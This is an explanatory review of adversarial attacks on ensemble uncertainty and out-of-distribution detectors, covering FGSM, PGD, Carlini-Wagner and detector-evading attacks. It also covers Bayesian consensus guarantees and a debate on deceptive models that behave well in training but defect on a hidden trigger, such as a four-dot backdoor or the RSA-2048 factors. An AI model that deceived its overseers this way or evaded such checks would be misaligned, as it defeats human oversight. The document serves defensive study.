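# Adversarial inputs against ensemble uncertainty and out-of-distribution detection

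## Ensembles, disagreement scores and adaptive attacks

An ensemble is a set of machine learning models, called members, that perform the same task. Combining their outputs usually makes predictions more accurate. When members that all do well on ordinary data give different answers for a new input, that input is probably unlike the training data. Engineers therefore use disagreement between members to send doubtful cases to a person and to catch out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different source than the training data.

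Disagreement fails as a warning signal when the ensemble's members make the same mistake. Suppose five neural networks read the digits on bank cheques, and a cheque goes to a clerk whenever the five disagree. A forger takes the scan of a 3 and changes the grey level of many pixels so slightly that a person would hardly notice and would still read a 3. All five networks return an 8, each with a probability above 0.95, and because they agree, the cheque never goes to the clerk. The altered scan is an adversarial input, meaning one that somebody searched for, usually by making a small change to a natural input, so that a model or detector would fail on it.

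### Where the members come from

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed the design that later work treats as the reference. A deep ensemble is a handful of networks, five by default, that one trains separately on the full training set, each from different random starting weights and with the data in a different order. The three researchers also tried giving every network its own random resample of the data, which made the results worse. For an input $x$, the ensemble's prediction is the plain average of the members' probabilities:

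$$\bar p(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m(y\mid x)$$

Monte Carlo dropout gets its ensemble members from a single network. Dropout is a training method that switches off a random fraction of the network's units at every step. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on at prediction time and runs the same input through the network many times, say, thirty. Each run uses a different random subset of the units, and the thirty outputs serve as the members' predictions. This requires one training run instead of five, but the members share their weights.

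A Bayesian neural network starts with a prior, a probability distribution over all settings of the weights, and uses the training data to update it to a posterior. The ensemble's members are random draws from that posterior, which nobody can compute exactly for a real network. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) points out that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a simulation method whose samples approach the true posterior, is practical only up to a few hundred thousand weights. For larger networks, researchers use variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior.

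*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a survey of these methods by Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), calls deep ensembles the de facto gold standard. The usual explanation is that separately trained networks reach different solutions, while dropout and the common variational methods explore solutions close to a single one. However, the benchmarks supporting that judgement use corrupted or unfamiliar data, not inputs chosen to fool the ensemble.

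### Measuring disagreement

The standard measure of how uncertain a prediction is, its entropy, is $H(p)=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c$. It is zero for a certain prediction and reaches $\ln 2\approx 0.69$ for an even split between two classes; with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The entropy of the average prediction splits exactly into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total uncertainty}}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)}_{\text{mean of the members' entropies}}+\underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

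The mutual information $I$ is a disagreement score, which grows as the members' predictions differ more. It measures how much learning the true label would reveal about which member is right. Researchers therefore treat it as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty about which model is right, and the mean entropy as a measure of noise in the data that further training would not remove. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that this split is a modelling convention, because the same variation can count as either kind depending on the chosen class of models.

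A three-member ensemble with two classes is enough to show how the parts behave. The true label is 3, the alternative is 8, and the table gives the probability each member assigns to 3.

| Members' probabilities for "3" | Average | Total (nats) | Mean of members' entropies | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.633 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.633, 0.633, 0.633 | 0.633 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0 |
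| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 (after an attack) | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |

The top two rows have the same average and the same total uncertainty, but the members disagree only in the top row. A detector that uses total entropy gives both rows the same score. In the bottom row, an attacker has moved all three members' outputs to 0.1. The ensemble now wrongly predicts 8, with half its previous total uncertainty and no disagreement.

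Smith and Gal (2018) point out in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* that an attacker who pushes the average prediction towards a confident wrong answer also limits the disagreement between ensemble members, without ever computing it. The mutual information measures this disagreement and cannot exceed the total uncertainty (the entropy of the average prediction), because entropies are never negative. If the average puts 99% on one of two classes, the total is 0.056 nats, and the mutual information can be no higher.

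Many detectors use the variance of the members' probabilities instead. Smith and Gal show that, up to a constant factor, this variance is the leading term in a series expansion of the mutual information. In the top row of the table, the variance summed over both classes is 0.28, and the mutual information is 0.33. Both measures depend on the members' probabilities rather than a count of their votes. Two members at 0.4 and 0.6 choose opposite labels, but their mutual information is only 0.02 nats because both are close to undecided.

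### From a score to a detector

A disagreement score $s(x)$ becomes a detector when it is given a threshold $\tau$. The system predicts when $s(x)\le\tau$ and otherwise abstains, either by rejecting the input or by asking a person. The false positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs that the detector rejects, and the true positive rate is the share it rejects of the inputs it should reject. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

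Researchers often summarise the trade-off with the AUROC, the area under the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. But the AUROC also gives weight to thresholds that nobody would use. For example, at a false positive rate of 10%, a service that handles a million ordinary images a day would send 100,000 of them to its staff. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, therefore ask designers to report at least the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%.

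When the purpose is to avoid errors, the risk-coverage curve is a more direct measure. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the system predicts, and risk is the error rate on those inputs. With a useful score, risk falls as a stricter threshold reduces coverage. An attack can reverse this trend if altered inputs have lower scores than natural ones, because a stricter threshold then rejects the natural inputs first.

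### How an attacker searches

An attack needs a limit on how much the attacker may change the input, called the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$. Most work on images limits the largest change to any pixel (the $L_\infty$ distance), the Euclidean length of the change ($L_2$), or the number of pixels changed ($L_0$).

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) starts with a linear model, where it is easiest to see why small changes suffice. Suppose the model's output is $w\cdot x$, with $n$ pixels and weights of average magnitude $m$. If the attacker moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the small effects add up and the output increases by $\varepsilon mn$. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and when the weights have equal magnitude, their typical effect is $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}$. For a digit of 28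 by 28 pixels, the attacker's change therefore has 28 times the effect of a typical random one.

Neural networks are close enough to linear over short distances for the same trick to work. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes the gradient of the loss $L$, which measures how wrong the prediction is, with respect to the pixels, and makes one step:

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

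Here $\theta$ is the network's weights and $y$ is the true label. Goodfellow and colleagues altered images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using $\varepsilon=0.25$ on pixel values from 0 to 1. One network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. For an ensemble detector, the high confidence is more worrying than the error rate, because confident members leave little entropy in which disagreement could show.

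Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step many times with a smaller step size $\alpha$. After each step an operation $\Pi$ moves the result back to the nearest input within the budget:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal S}\Big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big)$$

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues restarted PGD for each of several images from 100,000 random points in $\mathcal S$, the set of allowed changes, and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would do little better. This is not proof, and they acknowledge that isolated points with higher loss may exist.

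Carlini and Wagner turned the problem around in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). Instead of fixing a budget, their attack looks for the nearest image that the network assigns to a chosen wrong class $t$:

$$\min_{x'}\ \|x'-x\|_2^2+c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}Z(x')_i-Z(x')_t,\ -\kappa\Big)$$

The $Z_i$ are the logits, the network's raw class scores before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. The second term falls as the logit of class $t$ rises relative to the largest other logit, and stops falling once class $t$ leads by $\kappa$. A larger $\kappa$ makes the mistake more confident but requires a larger change to the input. The attack uses binary search to find the constant $c$, which balances closeness to the original input against success. This works because logits vary over a fairly narrow range. If the second term used probabilities, which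 vary over several orders of magnitude, no single $c$ would suit the whole search.

Each of these searches can be extended to several members by changing what it optimises. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review, lists three common ways to do this, which are to average the members' probabilities, their logits or their losses. To evade a detector as well, the attacker adds a term that is positive while the input would trigger the detector, for instance $\max(s(x')-\tau,0)$.

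Some attacks target only the uncertainty score. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, distinguish overconfidence attacks, which lower the score whether or not the predicted label is right, from underconfidence attacks, which raise it until users stop trusting the system or get too many alarms to handle. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) tested both kinds. Small changes to the images, chosen to shift predictive entropy, left a Bayesian network unable to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones, though lowering the entropy for unfamiliar images was harder than raising it for familiar ones.

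### What the attacker knows

A static attack ignores the detector, while an adaptive attack takes it into account, and their results can differ greatly. One of the ten detectors in the 2017 study by Carlini and Wagner was a network with an extra output class for adversarial inputs. It caught 98.5% of the MNIST images they had made against the undefended network. When they aimed the same algorithm at the defended network, it succeeded every time, and the average $L_2$ change rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. A detector based on dropout was harder to evade than the rest, but an attack built for it also succeeded.

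Attackers also differ in access. A white-box attacker can see the weights and gradients of the classifier and the detector. Without this access, a black-box attacker must rely on transfer, which occurs when an adversarial input made on one model also works against another. In the 2017 study, the black-box attacker knows which defence is in place, trains a substitute model with the same defence on separate data, attacks the substitute, and sends the resulting images to the real system. An attack can therefore be both adaptive and black-box, because an attacker can know a detector's design without having its weights.

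Tests with fixed attacks tend to overstate a defence's robustness. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on language-model agents, notes that many image defences had high reported robustness against fixed attacks but failed once someone adapted the attack. A later study broke thirteen more whose designers had already run adaptive tests. A designer's failure to break a defence is therefore weak evidence that it is robust, even when the designer used adaptive attacks.

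### Random members and masked gradients

A deep ensemble has fixed members, so a white-box attacker can compute gradients through all five. Dropout and posterior sampling draw new members for every prediction. The gradient through a single draw leads to an input that fools that draw, and the next draw may well get it right. The remedy, expectation over transformation, is to sample several members at each step and attack the loss of their average prediction:

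$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\nabla_x L\big(\mathbb E[p(x)],y\big)\Big)$$

Feng and colleagues found ten draws per step sufficient. They also insist on averaging the members' probabilities before computing the loss, because the average of the members' losses is a different target. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability for the true label, so one member with a probability near zero can dominate the average loss. Suppose there are two labels, and three members give the true one probabilities of 0.0001, 0.9 and 0.9. Their average loss is 3.14, but their average probability is 0.60, so the ensemble still answers correctly, and the members disagree strongly. If all three probabilities are 0.3, the average loss is only 1.20, yet the ensemble is wrong. Maximising the average loss therefore favours the first case, even though it is useless to the attacker.

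The inequality helps an attacker who instead lowers the loss on a chosen wrong label. If the average loss for that label is close to zero, every member must assign the label a high probability.

Even an attack with a sensible objective fails if the gradients carry no information. Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes gradient search fail even though adversarial inputs exist. Defensive distillation, a training method proposed as a defence, masks gradients by inflating the logits. If the top logit leads by 110, for example, the other classes' probabilities round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, the gradient vanishes, and FGSM has no direction to move in. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) shrank the logits before the softmax, made two other minor changes, and got the network to return a wrong class of their choosing on 96.4% of images.

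Masking can also be accidental. In papers from 2020 and 2022, Carbone, Bortolussi and colleagues reported that a Bayesian network, sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, still classified 97% of MNIST digits correctly under a PGD attack. Feng and colleagues found that the code averaged gradients where it should have averaged predictions, applied the softmax twice, and used logits so large that the gradient was zero for a large fraction of the images. After they corrected these errors, accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack was 2.19%.

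They recommend watching the gradients during an attack and enlarging the budget when the attack fails. With a large enough budget the attacker may replace the whole image, so if the attack still fails, the search is at fault. Another check, from the 2016 paper that introduced the Carlini–Wagner attack, is to make high-confidence adversarial inputs on an undefended model and see whether they also fool the defended one. However, *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark in which language models write attacks on published defences, describes evaluating such defences as challenging even for expert researchers.

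### How often, and whether at all

Two questions about an ensemble are easy to run together. One is how often its members agree on a wrong label when inputs come from some distribution, such as next month's cheques. The other is whether any input within the attacker's budget exists on which they do. Mądry and colleagues express the contrast as two quantities that a designer could try to make small, the average loss and the average worst-case loss:

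$$\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

Suppose a natural scan has a one in a billion chance of falling in the region where all five cheque readers agree on the same wrong answer. A test on a million natural scans will miss that region with a probability of 99.9%. From a clean test, the bank can conclude with 95% confidence that such errors occur on fewer than about three in a million natural scans, which may be all it needs to know about honest customers. But a forger using PGD starts from one particular scan and follows the gradient, so it doesn't matter how rarely the inputs along the way occur naturally. A region of tiny probability can still lie within the perturbation budget of nearly every scan. Goodfellow and colleagues had this in mind when they compared trained classifiers to a "Potemkin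 village", because they work well on natural data but fail elsewhere.

An experiment by Feng and colleagues shows that random noise is a poor substitute for an adversarial search when testing a network. They tested a Bayesian network on equal numbers of clean and altered images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and averaged its accuracy on the images it accepted over rejection rates from 0 to 99%. The average was 99.4% when the alteration was random noise with a standard deviation equal to the attack budget. It fell to 19.9% when a search first flipped the predicted label and then lowered the uncertainty, whereas rejecting images at random would give about 50%.

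For an ensemble, the second question also requires that a single input work on all the members at once. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) measures how many distinct altered versions of an image an attacker needs to fool a given share of a pool of models. It compares three pools of MNIST classifiers. In the first, the models differ only in their starting weights, much as in a deep ensemble; in the second, they also differ in training data and procedure; in the third, they differ in architecture as well. At a budget of 0.05 per pixel, the attacker needed substantially more distinct inputs for the pool with mixed architectures than for either of the other two. The paper counts a model as fooled whenever its answer changes, so one image may fool every member and still leave them disagreeing about the wrong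 label. Fooling every member in this sense is therefore easier than also evading a detector that measures disagreement.

Only a proof covering every allowed input can establish that no bad input exists, because any number of searches could miss one. Such proofs exist for Bayesian mixtures, provided that a correct model is among the hypotheses.

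## What a Bayesian mixture guarantees when anyone may choose the input

Suppose one of the bank's five cheque readers is right about every possible scan, though nobody knows which one. The bank accepts a digit only when all five agree, so no forger can get a wrong digit accepted, no matter how long they search or how much they know about the networks.

For the proof, let $f_1,\dots,f_n$ be the models and let $f^*(x)$ be the correct label of input $x$. Suppose one of the models, $f_j$, equals $f^*$ on every input. If all the models return the same label $y$ for some $x$, then $y=f_j(x)=f^*(x)$, so $y$ is correct. The proof requires no assumption about the distribution of inputs, so it covers inputs found by gradient search as well as natural ones.

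For models that return probabilities, the lowest probability can take the place of unanimity. The system outputs each label $y$ with probability $\min_i p_i(y\mid x)$. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the system asks a person with the probability left over. Because the correct model's probability $p^*(y\mid x)$ is one of the numbers compared,

$$\min_i p_i(y\mid x)\le p^*(y\mid x)\qquad\text{for every }x\text{ and }y.$$

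The system is therefore never more likely to output a wrong label by itself than the correct model would be. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (Abram Demski, 2021) calls this family of rules the consensus algorithm and points out that a malign model can only agree with the good model or block the output. Blocking can still do damage, because an attacker who wants to overload the clerk with doubtful cheques only has to find inputs on which the models disagree.

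### Choosing which models to consult

Nobody can promise the bank that one of its five models is correct, so a Bayesian starts with a far larger set and uses data to rank the models. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) presents an algorithm that applies this idea to imitation learning, where a program learns to act as a human demonstrator would. At each step the program, called the imitator, either picks an action or asks the demonstrator to pick one. In the cheque example, the scans are observations, the digits are actions and the clerk is the demonstrator. A model is "correct" if it matches the clerk's probabilities, including the clerk's occasional mistakes.

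Earlier guarantees for imitation learning assumed that the environment restarts, so the learner can practise on many similar episodes. Cohen et al. drop this assumption and allow any environment, including one with an adversary who reacts to everything that has happened so far.

The programmers choose a finite or countably infinite set $\Pi$ of demonstrator models, a positive prior weight $w(\pi)$ for each, and a threshold $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. At step $t$, with $h_{<t}$ standing for the history so far, the imitator does the following:

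1. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule, $w(\pi\mid h_{<t})\propto w(\pi)\prod_{k}\pi(a_k\mid h_{<k})$. The product runs only over those earlier steps $k$ at which the demonstrator chose the action $a_k$, so the imitator never treats its own actions as evidence.
2. It ranks the models by posterior weight and keeps each model whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. At most $1/\alpha$ models can pass. Call the selected set $\Pi^\alpha_t$.
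3. It takes each action $a$ with the lowest probability that any selected model gives it, $\min_{\pi\in\Pi^\alpha_t}\pi(a\mid h_{<t})$.
4. It asks the demonstrator with the leftover probability, $\theta_t=1-\sum_a\min_{\pi\in\Pi^\alpha_t}\pi(a\mid h_{<t})$.

A smaller $\alpha$ admits more models, which makes the imitator safer but also makes it query the demonstrator more often. The paper recommends a value a few orders of magnitude below $w(\pi^d)$, the prior weight of the true demonstrator model $\pi^d$. The programmers have to estimate this weight because they don't know which model is the true one.

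### A model that errs on one trigger

In a minimal example, $\Pi$ has two members and every scan shows a 3 or a 9. The clerk misreads one scan in a hundred, so the correct model gives the right digit probability 0.99. The deceptive model makes the same predictions except on scans with four faint dots in one corner, where it gives the wrong digit probability 0.99. None of the bank's 60,000 training scans has the dots, so both models assign the same probability to every training label, and their relative weights remain unchanged from the prior. Suppose the deceptive model has weight 0.99 and the correct model 0.01, with $\alpha=0.0001$.

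A forger now submits a 3 with the four dots.

| | "3" | "9" | Ask the clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct model (weight 0.01) | 0.99 | 0.01 | |
| Deceptive model (weight 0.99) | 0.01 | 0.99 | |
| Weighted average | 0.02 | 0.98 | |
| Lowest probabilities | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

The weighted average is the ordinary Bayesian prediction, and it is confidently wrong. A disagreement score would not help much either, because the mutual information, weighted in the same way, is only 0.04 nats, compared with 0.33 for a two-against-one split among three equal members. The minimum, however, counts a selected model fully regardless of its weight. The imitator asks the clerk with probability 0.98, and when the clerk answers "3", Bayes' rule multiplies the correct model's relative weight by 99, which makes the two models' weights equal. The same answer on the next dotted 3 would put the correct model ahead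 by 99 to 1.

All of this depends on the threshold. With $\alpha=0.05$, the correct model's weight of 0.01 would be too small for it to be selected, and the imitator would return a 9 with probability 0.99 without making a query.

Now suppose the bank trains a deep ensemble of five networks on the same 60,000 scans. The correct and the deceptive behaviour fit the training labels equally well, so nothing in the data prevents all five networks from learning the deceptive one. If they do, each network gives "9" a probability of 0.99 on the forger's scan, and their disagreement is zero, so the clerk never sees the cheque.

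Drawing the five members at random from the exact posterior would hardly help. There would be a 95% chance ($0.99^5$) that all five were copies of the deceptive model, and the bank would need 459 draws for a 99% chance of including the correct model even once. The imitator goes down a ranked list of models, but a sampler mostly returns those with the most weight, so the guarantee does not carry over to Bayesian networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, however accurate the sampler.

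### What the theorems bound

Everything rests on the true model staying in the selected set. Cohen and colleagues call this event $E$ and prove that, whatever the environment does,

$$P(E)=P\big(\pi^d\in\Pi^\alpha_t\text{ for all }t\big)\ \ge\ 1-\frac{\alpha}{w(\pi^d)}.$$

In the cheque example this comes to 99%. The proof follows the inverse of the true model's posterior weight, $z_t=1/w(\pi^d\mid h_{<t})$. It changes only when the demonstrator answers, and the answer is $a$ with probability $\pi^d(a)$. Leaving out the history to keep the line short, and summing over the actions that the demonstrator might take,

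$$\mathbb E[z_{t+1}]=\sum_a\pi^d(a)\,\frac{\sum_\pi w_t(\pi)\,\pi(a)}{w_t(\pi^d)\,\pi^d(a)}\ \le\ \frac{1}{w_t(\pi^d)}=z_t.$$

So $z_t$ never rises on average. The chance that a non-negative quantity of this kind ever grows by a factor of $k$ is at most $1/k$. Here $z_t$ starts at $1/w(\pi^d)$ and would have to reach $1/\alpha$ before the true model could drop out. Since the inequality holds after any history, the forger may inspect all the weights before choosing the next scan, but must not control the clerk's answer.

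A system that always asked would be safe and useless, so the paper also bounds the asking. With $|\mathcal A|$ the number of actions,

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^3\Big]\ \le\ s_\alpha:=|\mathcal A|\,\alpha^{-3}\Big(\frac{24}{w(\pi^d)}+12\Big).$$

The imitator may keep asking forever, but less and less often. The theorem's limit is too large to be a useful bound on the clerk's workload. In the paper's simulation of a travel agent's assistant, with about half a million candidate models and $\alpha=10^{-14}$, the assistant asked about 487 times in 32,768 steps. If the models start with equal weights, the theorem's limit for this case is roughly $2\times10^{50}$. The paper calls the cubic dependence on $\alpha$ unfortunate and leaves open whether it can be improved.

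Their main result concerns harm. Let $B$ be any bad event in the first $t$ steps, let $P^d(B)$ be its probability if the demonstrator chose every action, and let $P^i(B\cap E)$ be the probability that it happens under the imitator while the true model stays selected. Then

$$P^i(B\cap E)\le\frac{t^2s_\alpha}{\Big(\log\frac{t^2s_\alpha}{27P^d(B)}-3\log\log\Big(1+\frac{t^{2/3}s_\alpha^{1/3}}{3P^d(B)^{1/3}}\Big)\Big)^3}.$$

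This theorem also requires what the paper calls fairness, meaning that neither the environment nor the demonstrator may react to whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose an earlier action. A forger can violate this condition if he notices that some cheques take a day longer and concludes that the clerk looked at them.

The bound goes to zero as $P^d(B)$ does, but extremely slowly. In the cheque example, $s_\alpha$ is about $4.8\times10^{15}$, and even for a single scan the bound stays above 1 unless $P^d(B)$ is below $e^{-169{,}000}$. An inequality in the proof is much more useful over short periods. While the true model stays selected, the imitator's total probability of any action, including actions it gets by asking, is at most $1+\theta_t$ times the demonstrator's. This factor is never more than 2, so over $t$ steps a bad event becomes at most $2^t$ times as likely. Over ten cheques,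 an event with a one-in-a-million chance under the clerk has at most about a one-in-a-thousand chance under the imitator.

The chance that the true model drops out must be added to either figure. The only bound on that chance is $\alpha/w(\pi^d)$, here 1%. Keeping a one-in-a-billion disaster that rare requires an $\alpha$ a billion times smaller than $w(\pi^d)$, and $s_\alpha$ grows as the cube of the factor by which $\alpha$ is reduced.

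*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) uses the same reasoning to bound the probability of harm under the true theory of the world. If $\alpha$ is below $\delta$ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the selected theories include the true one at every step. The highest harm probability that any selected theory assigns is then an upper bound on the true probability. This bound holds for all inputs at once, so searching for a harmful input that looks harmless does not make the bound more likely to fail.

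### When deceptive models carry most of the weight

Cohen presented the result to AI safety researchers in a forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (Cohen, 2021). The inner alignment problem is that training may select a model that pursues a goal other than the one its designers intended. Such a model could predict perfectly to keep its weight in the mixture high, then give a false prediction when it would do the most damage. Cohen proposes that the system ask for help whenever plausible models disagree.

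Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that the true model's prior weight is probably less than $2^{-10^{14}}$, which makes any bound in $1/w(\pi^d)$ worthless as it stands. The weight is so small because $\Pi$ must be broad enough to contain the demonstrator, which is the theorem's main assumption. To be reasonably sure of this, the paper suggests including every linear-time program, with a prior that halves for each extra bit of length. A demonstrator model of only 100 bits then starts with a weight of about $10^{-30}$, and the imitator may have to consult more than $10^{30}$ programs.

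Cohen answered that data would quickly eliminate many of the competing models. He guessed that at least half of the models with more prior weight than the true one would mispredict the first paragraph they are given. The paper similarly suggests asking the demonstrator about everything for a while and using the resulting posterior as the new prior. This works against models that are often wrong, but does nothing against a model that is wrong only on scans with four dots, so the outcome still depends on the weight of the true model relative to the deceptive ones.

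Christiano and Cohen disagreed about this ratio. Christiano would not be surprised if, among models a trillion bits long, the intended one took 100 more bits to specify than an effective deceptive one, which would give it $2^{-100}$ of the deceptive model's weight. Cohen expected the intended model to be shorter, because a deceptive model has to compute the truth and also work out when to depart from it, so the part that computes the truth should be shorter than the whole. Christiano objected that a part can be longer than the whole, because a short program can generate a long one and then run it. I find no answer to this objection in the exchange.

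Demski's review likewise concludes that nobody knows how to prove that a deceptive model must be more complex than an honest one.

However, deceptive models can hold a large majority of the weight without winning. The danger is that the threshold excludes the true model. Evan Hubinger described a set of deceptive models that all copy the true model until it drops out of the selection, then err together. Cohen replied that this will not happen if $\alpha$ is low enough. The argument about $z_t$ explains why, since a model that copies the true one gains no weight relative to it. In the cheque example, the ratio was still 99 to 1 after 60,000 scans.

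Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched a rule that instead limits the total weight of malign models. For deterministic models and two labels, it adds up the prior weight of the surviving models that predict each label. It outputs a label if every surviving model predicts it, or if its lead is greater than $\varepsilon$, an upper limit on the total weight of all malign models. Otherwise it requests the correct label. Malign models can then never determine which label the rule outputs. With deterministic versions of the two cheque models and $\varepsilon=0.99$, the lead on the dotted scan is 0.98, so the rule requests the label from the clerk. If the designer had guessed $\varepsilon=0.1$, the rule would have output a 9. Kosoy conceded that finding the right value is not easy.

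Christiano also raised two practical worries. Efficient learning algorithms probably run one hypothesis most of the time, so consulting many could multiply the computation needed for every prediction. Waiting for an answer may also be unsafe if many systems stop to request one at the same moment.

### Which assumptions a trained ensemble meets

The theorems need realizability, meaning that $\Pi$ contains a model that matches the demonstrator on every input. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic in many settings, and leave open what happens when the set contains only a good approximation. A deep ensemble falls far short of realizability, because a network that a single step of FGSM can fool is not a correct model in the sense of the proof. Unanimity would still be safe if at least one member were right on each input, even if the correct member differed between inputs, but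 this assumption is nearly what the bank wanted to prove. Rejectron, an algorithm that refuses some test inputs, and the theory of backdoor defendability offer proofs that need no prior over models.

Honest answers are the only requirement that an ensemble with a clerk can meet as easily as a mixture can. Dishonest answers can do more harm to the mixture, because it learns from them. If a bribed clerk answered "9" to two dotted 3s, the correct model's weight would fall to about one in a million, below the threshold, and the imitator would stop asking. But honest answers correct the mixture, whereas a fixed ensemble repeats its mistake each time the dots appear.

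A deep ensemble has no explicit prior. The nearest equivalent is the tendency of training to find some solutions more readily than others, and no theorem ensures that this tendency gives a correct model enough weight. Hubinger argued that it may favour deceptive models. In his toy model, two systems plan in the same way and differ only in their goals. The honest one has to encode everything the designers want, while the deceptive one can have almost any goal, including a very simple one, and still behave well in training. Kosoy answered that deception requires a system to tell training from deployment, which training on synthetic environments might prevent. Hubinger doubted that any competitive system could be kept from telling them apart. For instance, it could learn from internet text whether anyone had factored RSA-2048, a published number whose prime factors nobody knows. A model that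 errs only when it sees those factors would pass every test, because testers cannot supply them.

The remaining requirement is to consult every plausible model. In the cheque example the threshold allows up to 10,000 of them, and a deep ensemble has five. Demski mentions retraining a network 100 times with different starting weights and settings as a practical substitute, and Kosoy thought that random starting points might yield something like the top models of a posterior. Hubinger expected networks from the same training process to behave very similarly, and more so as they grow larger. If so, adding more networks contributes few new hypotheses, and the ensemble's agreement on an input is weak evidence that the answer is right.

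## Deep ensembles on inputs that nobody chose to fool them

No theorem guarantees that a deep ensemble's uncertainty estimates are reliable, so the case for using one rests on experiments. In the experiments that made ensembles a standard tool, the unfamiliar images came from other datasets or were made by distorting images, for example with blur.

### Letters and corrupted photographs

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST digits and then tested them on NotMNIST, a set of letters in the same format. A network trained only on digits cannot label a letter correctly, so its prediction should be close to uniform, which means high entropy. As they added members, the entropy on letters rose much faster for deep ensembles than for Monte Carlo dropout, which still gave some letters an entropy near zero. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, going from one network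 to five cut the error rate from 22.2% to 19.1%, but going from five to ten cut it only to 18.7%.

The members agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1. So even an ordinary letter can get the same wrong answer from every member.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested calibration. A well-calibrated model is right on, for example, about 90% of the inputs for which its confidence is 90%. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. The researchers applied 16 kinds of distortion to test images, each at five strengths, and compared ten-member ensembles with methods that need less computation, including temperature scaling, which divides a network's logits by a constant fitted on held-out data. The table gives the calibration error over all the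 distorted versions of each dataset.

| | Single network | Temperature scaling | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.174 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet, median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet, upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.109 | 0.053 |

The ensemble's advantage is largest in the upper quartile, where the distortions do the most damage. But calibration got worse with stronger distortion for every method, and on a dataset of advertising clicks the ensemble's median error (0.100) was no better than a single network's (0.097). Results were worse in a test on bacterial DNA, which mixed the ten classes of bacteria the networks had learned with sixty they had never seen. Ensembles did best, but fewer than 65% of the predictions they made with at least 90% confidence were correct.

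### Current benchmarks

*probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 methods under one protocol. In its tests, near-OOD images resemble the training classes without belonging to them, while far-OOD images, such as close-ups of textures, differ more. The table shows the AUROC for some of the methods.

| | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
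| Single network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Single network, temperature scaling | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
| Single network, feature density | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.899 | 0.935 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |

Feature density measures how common an image's internal features are among the training images. The credal wrapper uses an ensemble but keeps the range of its members' probabilities instead of averaging them.

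The deep ensemble beats the plain single network in every column. On near-OOD images for ImageNet, however, the gain is only 0.006, and temperature scaling gains more with one network instead of five. The ensemble's gain may be small because Hofman and colleagues started their ImageNet networks from the same published weights, which may have left the members more alike than networks trained from scratch.

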